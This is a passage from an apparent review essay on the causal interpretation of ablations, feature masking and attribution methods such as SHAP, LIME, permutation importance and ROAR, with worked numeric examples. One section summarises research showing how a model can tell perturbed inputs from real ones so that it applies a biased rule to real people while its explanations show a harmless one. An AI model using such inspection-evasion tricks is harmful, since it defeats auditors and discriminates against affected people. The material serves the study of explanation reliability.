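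Showing that a structure never operates is much harder in a language model than in Network 1, which has only five inputs. Nobody can run every possible prompt, and an unusual one might switch on a computation that was inactive on all the test prompts. To do so, it would not have to reproduce the ablated state, which is usually impossible. Someone looking for rare dangerous behaviour may therefore care about potential influence, while someone explaining why the model answered "Mary" should care more about factual influence.

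### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Haavelmo also asked which relationships will still hold after something in the system changes. In his example, a driver on a flat, dry road could measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, and use the result to drive at any chosen speed. But the driver would learn nothing from this relationship about how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any part of the engine or the road changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relationship more autonomous if it holds under a wider range of changes.

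In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a related criticism of the large forecasting models of the time. These models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x contains outside influences such as government policy, θ is a set of estimated parameters and e is random shocks. To compare policies, economists put different values of x into the model and kept F and θ the same. Lucas objected that F and θ reflect decisions by households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy can change those expectations and therefore F and θ. He agreed that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but denied that this was evidence that they could evaluate policies.

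One of his examples is consumption. Suppose that households spend a fraction k of their permanent income, which is roughly what they expect to receive in the long run. Their income in any one year also includes temporary gains and losses. If the two parts vary independently, a regression of spending on current income has the slope

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

With k = 0.9 and variances of 4 for permanent income and 1 for temporary income, the slope is 0.72. If a new policy raises the variance of temporary income to 4, the slope falls to 0.45, even though households still spend 90% of their permanent income. The old slope was correct for the old data but would give bad predictions under the new policy.

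A network's weights do not depend on expectations, so the equations f₁ and f₃ stay the same during an ablation. A researcher's simplified description of the network may become false, however. "The output equals a" is true of network 1 in every natural run but false when zero replaces b. "The output equals a + ReLU(a − b)" is true in both cases, so it is more autonomous.

Whether the simpler description has failed depends on its purpose. It fully describes what network 1 outputs on its five inputs, but it poorly predicts what happens when someone removes a part. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) notes that a model may be invariant to some changes and not to others, so a claim that it is robust should specify the changes. For an ablation study, that means specifying the edits under which the description should still hold.

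### Surgical edits and natural states

The philosopher James Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if Y would change under a surgical change to X, meaning one that could affect Y only through X.

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) applies this requirement to attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each word. Researchers often displayed these weights as an explanation of a model's decision, but two studies argued that they are unreliable explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different weights that gave the same outputs, and in some cases could scramble the weights at random without harming performance. Serrano and Smith (2019) set many weights to zero, sometimes more than 90% of them, and the model's decision often stayed the same.

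Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that these experiments changed the attention layer while keeping the rest of the model fixed, even though the two had been trained together. When they required the altered weights to be consistent with a trained model, they found that they could change the weights much less without changing the output.

Grimsley and colleagues go further and argue that attention weights can't provide causal explanations at all. They reason that attention is one part of a large system of connected variables, and that researchers can't change it while holding the others constant, so edits to it are not surgical.

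This conclusion seems too strong. Editing a late layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and a researcher can also freeze any later activation. Holding everything else constant also isn't always necessary. Grimsley and colleagues give the example of a variable D that affects H only through other variables. If we hold those variables fixed, changing D can't affect H, so a researcher who wants D's total effect should let those variables change.

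Their argument does point to a real conflict, however, between changing one thing at a time and keeping the model in states it reaches naturally. The earlier layers determine the attention weights, so an edit that changes only the weights puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in natural runs. Interpretability researchers can isolate a change more easily than economists usually can, but they have to justify applying the result to natural runs.

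### The extrapolator's circle

Economists face a similar problem when they apply the results of an experiment in one population to another. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of smaller school classes, which may help more where teachers are better. Suppose that the effect of a given reduction in class size is

β + γW,

where W is teacher quality, β is the effect when W is zero, and γ is how much the effect grows with W. If β = 1, γ = 0.5 and W = 6 in the experiment, the effect there is 4. In a second district with W = 2, the predicted effect is 2.

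The prediction assumes that γ is the same in both places. The surest way to check would be to vary class size and teacher quality in the second district, but that would measure the effect of class size there directly and make the original experiment redundant. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle, in which extrapolating safely can require knowing so much about the target population that extrapolation is no longer needed.

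In an ablation study, the edited runs correspond to the experiment and the natural runs correspond to the target. To apply the result to natural runs, a researcher needs to know that the same computations produce the output in both kinds of run. But a researcher who already knew how the model produces its output on natural inputs might not need the ablation.

Partial knowledge of the target can break the circle, and Khosrowi considers the philosopher Daniel Steel's strategy for getting it. Experiments showed that aflatoxin B1, a toxin from mould, causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Steel proposed learning the mechanism in animals, then comparing it with the human one only at late stages that any effect has to pass through. Khosrowi doubts that this will help economists much, because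 they usually want to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has yet tried in the target population. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and developed cancer, and the question was whether the exposure had caused it.

Claims about what a component normally does are more like the aflatoxin case. A researcher can record the component, the output and every activation in between in any number of natural runs. In network 1, the researcher only needs to check whether a − b is ever positive, which doesn't take a full account of the network. Such a simple check is rarely available in real models, but their natural runs are much easier to inspect than a human population. Predicting how an ablated model will behave on new kinds of prompt is more like the economists' problem.

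### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Claims about algorithms face a further difficulty, because several algorithms may fit all the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

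Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies, one of which starts by looking for a circuit. For every possible circuit in the network, they removed everything outside it and kept the circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

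The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that might implement it. The researchers replaced the activations of candidate neurons with their values on another input, made the matching change in the algorithm, and compared the model's output with the algorithm's. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways of matching them to neurons for which the outputs always agreed, including some for each algorithm.

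The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, although the search covered only the smaller circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The total of 45,500 explanations depends partly on how the researchers counted. They treated two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons, so one algorithm could be counted many times. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so many different explanations can agree on all of them. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models are far larger than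 these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it's unclear how the counts would carry over.

Still, the experiments show that a circuit can score perfectly on a faithfulness test without being the only explanation. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class. An ablation can rule out the explanations that fail it, but those that pass remain in the class. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation either. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It matters more to someone who claims to have found the algorithm the model runs.

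### Matching claims to evidence

Closing each of these gaps requires an assumption. Lin and Liu list three for patching: the chosen components account for all the relevant causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the score reflects the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't test the first two, because the effect could have passed through a parallel or dormant pathway.

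None of the ten papers in their audit had a section on identification assumptions or a test that could have falsified those assumptions, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind the claim, and three separated the two only partly. The two papers that kept them separate were both mainly about how such scores can mislead.

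In the follow-up on 30 papers, the two coders found no dedicated section either, but they coded only the abstracts, which wouldn't normally show whether a paper has one. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions. The disagreement makes these counts unreliable, though Lin and Liu argue that it also supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code.

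Joshi and colleagues compare the estimand a claim requires with the one the evidence identifies. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe that predicts from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request provides evidence of an association. Changing the activations and seeing more refusals shows the effect of an intervention. A counterfactual claim would be that the model would have refused, rather than given a particular harmful answer, if its activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

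They place necessity on the top rung of the causal ladder, the counterfactual level, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input without the component. A researcher can compute this by choosing a replacement value for the component and rerunning the network on that input. It is harder to decide whether the edited run is what we meant by the model "without" the component.

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, coded the rung of each paper's method and the rung its wording implied, with some human checking. The wording implied a higher rung than the method's in 53.5% of the claims Claude could score. This share fell to 47% when they did not count common expressions such as "the circuit" as overclaims. Seven AI models then recoded the claims with a standard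 prompt, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% across models.

Joshi and colleagues stress that these figures concern wording and do not show that the findings are wrong. They coded hedged statements such as "may encode" the same way as unhedged ones. They also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules place it on the top rung, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Some of the measured gap therefore depends on how much causal meaning a reader gives to verbs like "encodes".

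## Masking input features: pixels, words and table columns

Unnatural cases are often easier to recognise in inputs than in activations. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both a person's sex and whether they are pregnant. A common way to test the importance of pregnancy is to shuffle that column of the table, but this produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model's outputs for pregnant men may reveal little about how it treats real people.

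### Three ways to remove a feature

As with activations, a researcher who removes a feature has to put something in its place. Let f be the model, k the values of the features K that stay, and R the features to remove. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three ways to define the model's output without R:

- Baseline removal sets R to fixed values r₀, such as zero or black: f(k, r₀).
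- Marginal removal draws R from its distribution in the whole dataset, whatever k is, and averages the outputs: E[f(k, R)].
- Conditional removal draws R only from cases that have the values k, and averages the outputs: E[f(k, R) | K = k].

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

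For example, suppose that a health survey records whether each person has ever smoked (a) and whether they smoke now (b), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half the people have never smoked, 40% smoke now and 10% have quit. The correlation between a and b is about 0.82. Nobody smokes now without ever having smoked, so (a, b) = (0, 1) is off the support. Consider two models of health risk:

- Model 1 outputs a and ignores b.
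- Model 2 outputs 1 if either a or b is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The models agree about everyone in the survey and differ only at (0, 1), where model 1 outputs 0 and model 2 outputs 1.

Both models output 1 for a current smoker. If we remove a by setting it to a baseline of zero, the input becomes (0, 1), so model 1's output falls to 0 while model 2's stays at 1. Marginal removal draws a = 0 half the time, so half of its queries use this same impossible input. Model 1's output falls to 0.5 on average, and model 2's stays at 1. Conditional removal draws a only from current smokers, who all have a = 1, so neither output changes.

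That last result seems wrong for model 1, which uses only a. It occurs because a can be inferred from b, so removing a alone loses no information. Many methods deal with overlapping features by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

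With conditional removal, model 1's output is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 once either is known. Whichever feature comes first gets a credit of 0.5 and the other gets none, so each averages 0.25. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Removal method | Model 1: credit for a and b | Model 2: credit for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zero) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
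| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Baseline and marginal removal correctly give b no credit in model 1, which doesn't use b. But they give different explanations for the two models, even though both models produce the same output for any real person. Conditional removal gives both models the same explanation, so it credits b even in model 1.

A fixed baseline also can't give any credit to a feature that already equals it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that an all-black baseline gave very little credit to the dark pixels in a photo, even where they seemed important. Using 1,000 training images as baselines and averaging the results gave those pixels much more credit.

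The choice of baselines also changes what the experiment measures. In the same study, a model predicted whether people would die within 15 years. With the general population as the baseline, the prediction for a 74-year-old man depended heavily on his age and sex. With other older men as the baseline, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more.

### True to the model or true to the data

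SHAP is a popular software package that computes Shapley values for a model's predictions. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined it with conditional removal but used marginal removal as an easier approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is the right definition, and that it was a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

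They reason that a model's inputs are the causes of its output. To find the effect of some inputs, we should set them to k and leave the others with their usual distribution. In Pearl's notation, where do() marks an intervention, this gives

E[Y | do(K = k)] = E[f(k, R)],

which is marginal removal. Merely observing K = k is different, because it also changes what we should expect R to be. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. We can enter "never smoked" for a current smoker without changing the person, so the relationship between the two facts in the outside world doesn't matter.

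Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal removal depends on how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features.

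Marginal removal got this wrong for about a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal erred because it combined some features from one case with the rest from another, which broke the correlations between them and created new outliers.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose of the explanation. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal when the explanation should be true to the model, as when someone who was refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. They recommend conditional removal when it should be true to the data, as when a biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug cares about the disease more than about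 any particular model.

For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the score by exactly that amount.

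The gene experiment gave more mixed results. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal removal did better when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. A researcher who wants an explanation that is true to the data can therefore also get one by choosing a different model.

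This compromise is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the outlier case. The question there was why a particular model had flagged a particular input. Chen and colleagues' rule calls for marginal removal for such questions, yet marginal removal often gave the wrong answer. The credits correctly described how the detector responds to spliced inputs, but the question was about the natural input.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position. Its method uses knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world to calculate each feature's total effect on the prediction, then splits that effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. Unlike the other methods, it requires a causal account of the features.

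### Models built to pass an inspection

The dispute has practical consequences, because a developer can exploit a model's freedom off the support. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute such as race. LIME explains a prediction by making many perturbed copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the outputs. The copies from LIME and SHAP often look unlike real data, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues used such a classifier to switch between two rules:

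- If the input looks real, apply the biased rule.
- If the input looks perturbed, apply a harmless rule.

The model discriminates against real people, but the explanation mostly reflects the harmless rule. One test used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and measured how often each feature ranked among the three most important. *SHLIME* (2025) used these results as the baseline for testing a possible defence.

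Frye and colleagues showed that a model's use of a feature can be hidden without a detector. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model gave the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The credit for sex fell to zero under marginal removal, but the two models' explanations stayed similar under conditional removal because other features still carried information about sex.

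Lin, Covert and Lee prove a general version of this result. If two models' outputs differ by at most D on every input in the data's support, they also differ by at most D after conditional removal of any set of features. For baseline or marginal removal, the bound is instead the largest gap on any input, including impossible ones. Shapley values and similar scores are weighted sums of these outputs, so two models that are equal on the data (D = 0) must receive equal attributions under conditional removal, but may receive different ones under the other two methods.

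A more general bound shows how the risk depends on the share of edited inputs that are realistic. If Q is the probability that a filled-in input is in the support, and no output is larger than B in size, then

gap after removal ≤ D × Q + 2B × (1 − Q).

In the smoking example, D = 0 and B = 1. Removing feature *a* marginally for a current smoker gives Q = 0.5, so the bound is 1, and the actual gap between the two models is 0.5. Removing it conditionally gives Q = 1, so the bound is 0.

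Conditional removal also has a weakness under the same analysis. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. This limit still holds after baseline or marginal removal, but it rises to L + 2BM after conditional removal, where M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes as the kept ones change. M can be large when one feature is nearly a linear combination of others. Strong correlation between features is the main reason to use conditional removal, but it can also make the explanations change abruptly between similar inputs.

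All this assumes we know the conditional distribution. In practice researchers have to estimate it, usually with another model, and Lin and colleagues describe the available procedures as complex and error-prone. Also, a feature can get credit under conditional removal even if the model doesn't use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths in a national health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional removal gave some of the credit to body mass index, which they had left out of the model. An auditor could use such credit to notice that a model may be relying on a proxy for a forbidden feature, but would need other evidence to show that it is.

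### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance applies marginal removal to one column of a whole dataset. The researcher shuffles the column and measures how much the model's total error rises:

importance of feature j = Σ [loss with column j shuffled − original loss],

where the sum runs over all the rows. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It's cheap and works with any model.

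Hooker and Mentch tested it on simulated data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, so they should have been equally important. Feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. The researchers fitted random forests, neural networks and linear regressions to 2,000 observations and repeated the process 50 times.

When all the features were independent, the three types of model gave the same ranking. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9. Linear regression still gave the right ranking because it had learned the correct formula, which also held for the unrealistic rows that shuffling created. Misleading results required both correlated features and a model flexible enough to make wrong predictions away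 from the data.

A simpler simulation showed how the forests went wrong. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with it. The training data lay close to a diagonal line, while the shuffled data filled the whole square around it. In the empty corners, each tree used averages from training points far away, some with a very different value of feature 1. Changing the irrelevant feature therefore changed the prediction. Neural networks instead made predictions in the corners that varied greatly from one training run to the next.

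Hooker and Mentch also tried four alternatives. In one, they drew new values for the feature conditional on the other features. In the other three, they trained a new model after dropping the feature, shuffling it or redrawing it conditionally. All four methods gave about the same ranking, and each gave features 1 and 2 lower importance when those two were correlated.

The formulas for a linear model explain why. If a feature has coefficient β, the average rise in squared error is

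- 2β² × Var(feature) after shuffling
- 2β² × Var(feature | other features) after a conditional draw.

If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of one given the other is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of its overall variance. Its importance therefore falls by 81% even though its coefficient is the same. These alternatives avoid extrapolation, but they measure what a feature adds beyond the others, so two useful features that duplicate each other can both look unimportant. According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable way to detect this is to remove pairs of features together and then retrain the model.

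With real data, retraining the model after shuffling a feature can change how important that feature appears. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked temperature highly, but temperature was quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and retrained the model.

Researchers are still working on replacements for unrestricted permutation. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. Mase, Owen and Seiler argue in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* that users can't trust an explanation that relies on impossible cases. They advocate cohort Shapley, which uses only observed cases.

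### Blacked-out pixels

Image researchers have usually relied on baselines, because it is hard to model the distribution of missing pixels given the rest of the photo. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much a baseline can reduce accuracy. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.68% of ImageNet photos correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with the average colour. Networks they trained from scratch on photos with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%.

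The remaining pixels held enough information to identify most of the photos. Much of the original network's collapse in accuracy therefore probably came from how unfamiliar the images looked, although that network may also have relied on fine detail that the new networks learned to do without.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photo of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. Across many photos with half the squares blacked out at random, the model's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions had little to do with the original subject. Jain and colleagues call this skew in the predictions missingness bias.

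The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight baseline colours, and the regions it picked out agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. They then removed the regions LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed about as often when they used a random ranking, so the test couldn't distinguish a good explanation from a meaningless one.

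Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and turn each one into a token, so a researcher can delete a patch's token without putting anything in its place. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer mostly kept its prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and that its mistakes were usually related to the right answer. With this model, LIME's ranking clearly beat a random one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends deleting tokens for the same reason.

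A shortened list of tokens may also be unlike anything in the transformer's training data. Deleting tokens seems to work mainly because of how the model responds to the gap, rather than because the shortened input resembles the training data. This would be worth checking for each new model.

### What retraining measures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) as a general test of explanations. An explanation method ranks the pixels in every image by importance. The researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test sets, then trains and tests a new network on the altered images. If the ranking was good, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and trained five networks for each setting. Three popular methods that use the network's gradients did no better than a random ranking.

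They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A deliberately bad ranking put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12.

Retraining keeps the training and test data alike, but it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and a model uses only the first. Masking the first column would change this model's output, but retraining without it would not lower accuracy, because the new model would use the second. Retraining therefore measures how much a new model could learn from the remaining data, rather than how a given model responds to an edit, which is what masking measures.

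Frye and colleagues found a close link between retraining and conditional removal. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These values matched the conditional Shapley values for the original forest.

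There is a mathematical reason for this. If a model's output is the true probability of y given all the features, then averaging it over the conditional distribution of the missing ones gives

E[f(k, R) | K = k] = P(y | K = k),

which is also what an ideal model trained only on K would output. For a very accurate model, conditional removal therefore describes the information in the data. It may reveal little about which of several equally accurate models we have.

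*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores are persistently biased in favour of blurry explanations, and recommends more caution in using them to rank methods.

### Masked words

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argued that without retraining we can't tell whether a model does worse because it lost information or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this isn't quite the right objection. They argue that for a given trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is clear, because the output changed when the words were replaced. A model that was familiar with masked text would be a different model.

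Their own objection is that we expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and masking can produce explanations that only partly do. Suppose we train a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explain its judgments by replacing each word with a special mask token. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask. Because the mask never appeared in the training data, the output for it depends largely on the network's random starting values and on technical settings, and so the explanation partly depends on them too.

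Hase and colleagues propose training models on masked inputs so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. For every example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to masked text. Some ways of removing words produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more. Jain and colleagues found similarly that a ResNet trained on images with half the patches missing changed its predictions less readily when patches were blacked out.

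Unlike ROAR, this approach explains the same model that does the task. Its main limitation is that the developer has to plan for it, because an auditor who retrains a finished model ends up with a different one.

### Controls in a heart-scan study

Careful controls can still help when retraining isn't possible. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied two networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that each beat pumps out. Researchers often check such models by making an attribution map, which highlights the regions that seem to matter, and measuring how much it overlaps an expert's outline of the ventricle. The overlap was 4.20 times chance for a convolutional network and 3.55 times chance for a transformer, which suggests that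 the two rely on the ventricle to a similar degree.

Han and Kim then masked the ventricle. A black patch would itself be a signal in an ultrasound image, so they filled the area with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the same scan. This keeps the typical brightness but destroys the structure. As a control, they did the same to an equally large area outside the ventricle. For each video they calculated

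u = |change from masking the ventricle| − |change from masking the control area|.

Masking the ventricle changed the convolutional network's estimate six times as much as masking the control area did, but for the transformer the ratio was only two. These ratios differed by a factor of three, while the models' overlap scores had differed by 18%.

A low u might only mean that the model relied on another region that the map had correctly found, so Han and Kim also masked the highlighted area outside the ventricle. The transformer depended on that area and not on the ventricle in only 3.3% of videos, and the convolutional network did so in 4.8%. Neither edit had a noticeable effect in 62% of videos for the transformer and 13% for the convolutional network. Because the fill was random, they repeated the whole procedure with new draws and found a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would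 mean no measurement noise.

The control area makes this much stronger evidence than masking alone, because it shows how the model reacts to scrambled pixels in general. But a heart with a scrambled ventricle is still unrealistic, and the scrambled patch could create false edges exactly where the model measures the heart's shape. Part of the sixfold difference may therefore come from disruption rather than lost information. Han and Kim also acknowledge the opposite risk. A model that used only the ventricle's position or brightness, or that got the same information from the surrounding muscle, would seem not to depend on the ventricle.

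The result also depended on how many frames they masked. The experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames in each clip, so it was natural to mask just those two, but the other 30 still showed the heart beating. When Han and Kim tested the transformer this way, masking the ventricle had slightly less effect than masking the control area, and in 95% of videos neither edit mattered.

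## What to put in place of a removed component

Researchers who ablate part of a network have to choose what to put in its place, as Han and Kim did with their heart scans. That choice can lead to quite different results, even for the same component and the same prompts.

### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let L(x, r) be the model's loss on x when r replaces that activation. The measured effect of an ablation is

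Δ = E[L(X, r)] − E[L(X, a(X))],

where E is the average over prompts X. The common methods differ only in r:

- Zero ablation uses r = 0.
- Mean ablation uses r = E[a(X)], the component's average over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses r = a(X′), where X′ is another prompt chosen at random, and averages the results over many choices.
- Noise ablation uses r = a(X) + ε, where ε is random noise, usually from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
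- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, uses r = c*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss E[L(X, c)].

Each kind of replacement has variants. Researchers sometimes add noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, as Li and Subramani note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Researchers also compute the mean in different ways. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but unrelated names, while Li and Subramani averaged over altered versions of a task's prompts, separately for each token position.

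| Replacement | What it preserves about the component | What it compares with the normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Neither its average nor its spread | No output |
| Mean | Its average | A typical output |
| Resample | Its marginal distribution, meaning how often it takes each value | The output for a different prompt |
| Noise | Its average, and some information about the prompt | A blurred version of the same output |
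| Optimal | Nothing in particular | The most helpful constant |

None of these methods preserves the joint distribution of the component and the rest of the network. Resampling comes closest, because it inserts only values that the component actually takes.

Optimal ablation never gives a larger Δ than zero ablation, mean ablation or resample ablation does on the same prompts. If r doesn't depend on the prompt, the average loss over the possible values of r can't be lower than the loss at the best single value, c*. This argument doesn't cover noise, which leaves some of the original information in place, or a mean that varies with the prompt's template.

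The constant may also help the model produce the right answer. If the right answer to every prompt in a task were "Paris", c* might push the model towards "Paris". Optimal ablation would then correctly show that the model can do the task without the component, but it would be a poor measure of how much the component normally contributes.

### Every effect compares two treatments

Economists define an effect as the difference between the outcomes of two specified treatments. Suppose someone would earn $60,000 a year with a university degree, $54,000 after an apprenticeship and $40,000 with neither. The degree adds $6,000 compared with the apprenticeship and $20,000 compared with neither, so "the effect of the degree" has no single value until we name the alternative.

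"The effect of removing this head" is incomplete unless it specifies what replaces the head's output. If one group replaces it with zeros and another with the head's output on a different input, they can report different effects without disagreeing.

The best replacement depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to delete a head to make a model faster should use zero, since deleting a head has the same effect on the residual stream as setting its output to zero. Optimal ablation suits Li and Janson's question of how well a model could perform without a component's information. Resampling is more useful for testing whether it matters that the component responded to this prompt rather than another.

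In resampling, the other prompt is part of the treatment. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, tested this in GPT-2 small with factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When they replaced the first MLP layer's output at the last token with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. They measured the average damage from such swaps as

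S = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y)),

where Y is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and Y′ is the same quantity after the swap. The squared gap between the values of Y for two unrelated prompts averages 2 Var(Y), so S = 1 means that the swap moved Y about as far as that.

Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common. When the prompts had different subjects and asked about different relations, such as citizenship or ownership, S was 0.214 for the first MLP layer. It fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. The tenth attention layer showed the opposite pattern, and its S fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject. The first MLP layer's output therefore seems to carry mostly information about the relation, and the tenth attention layer's output mostly information about the subject. Replacing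 the outputs with zeros couldn't have shown this difference, because zeros don't come from a prompt whose subject or relation can be matched.

### Why the same component gets different scores

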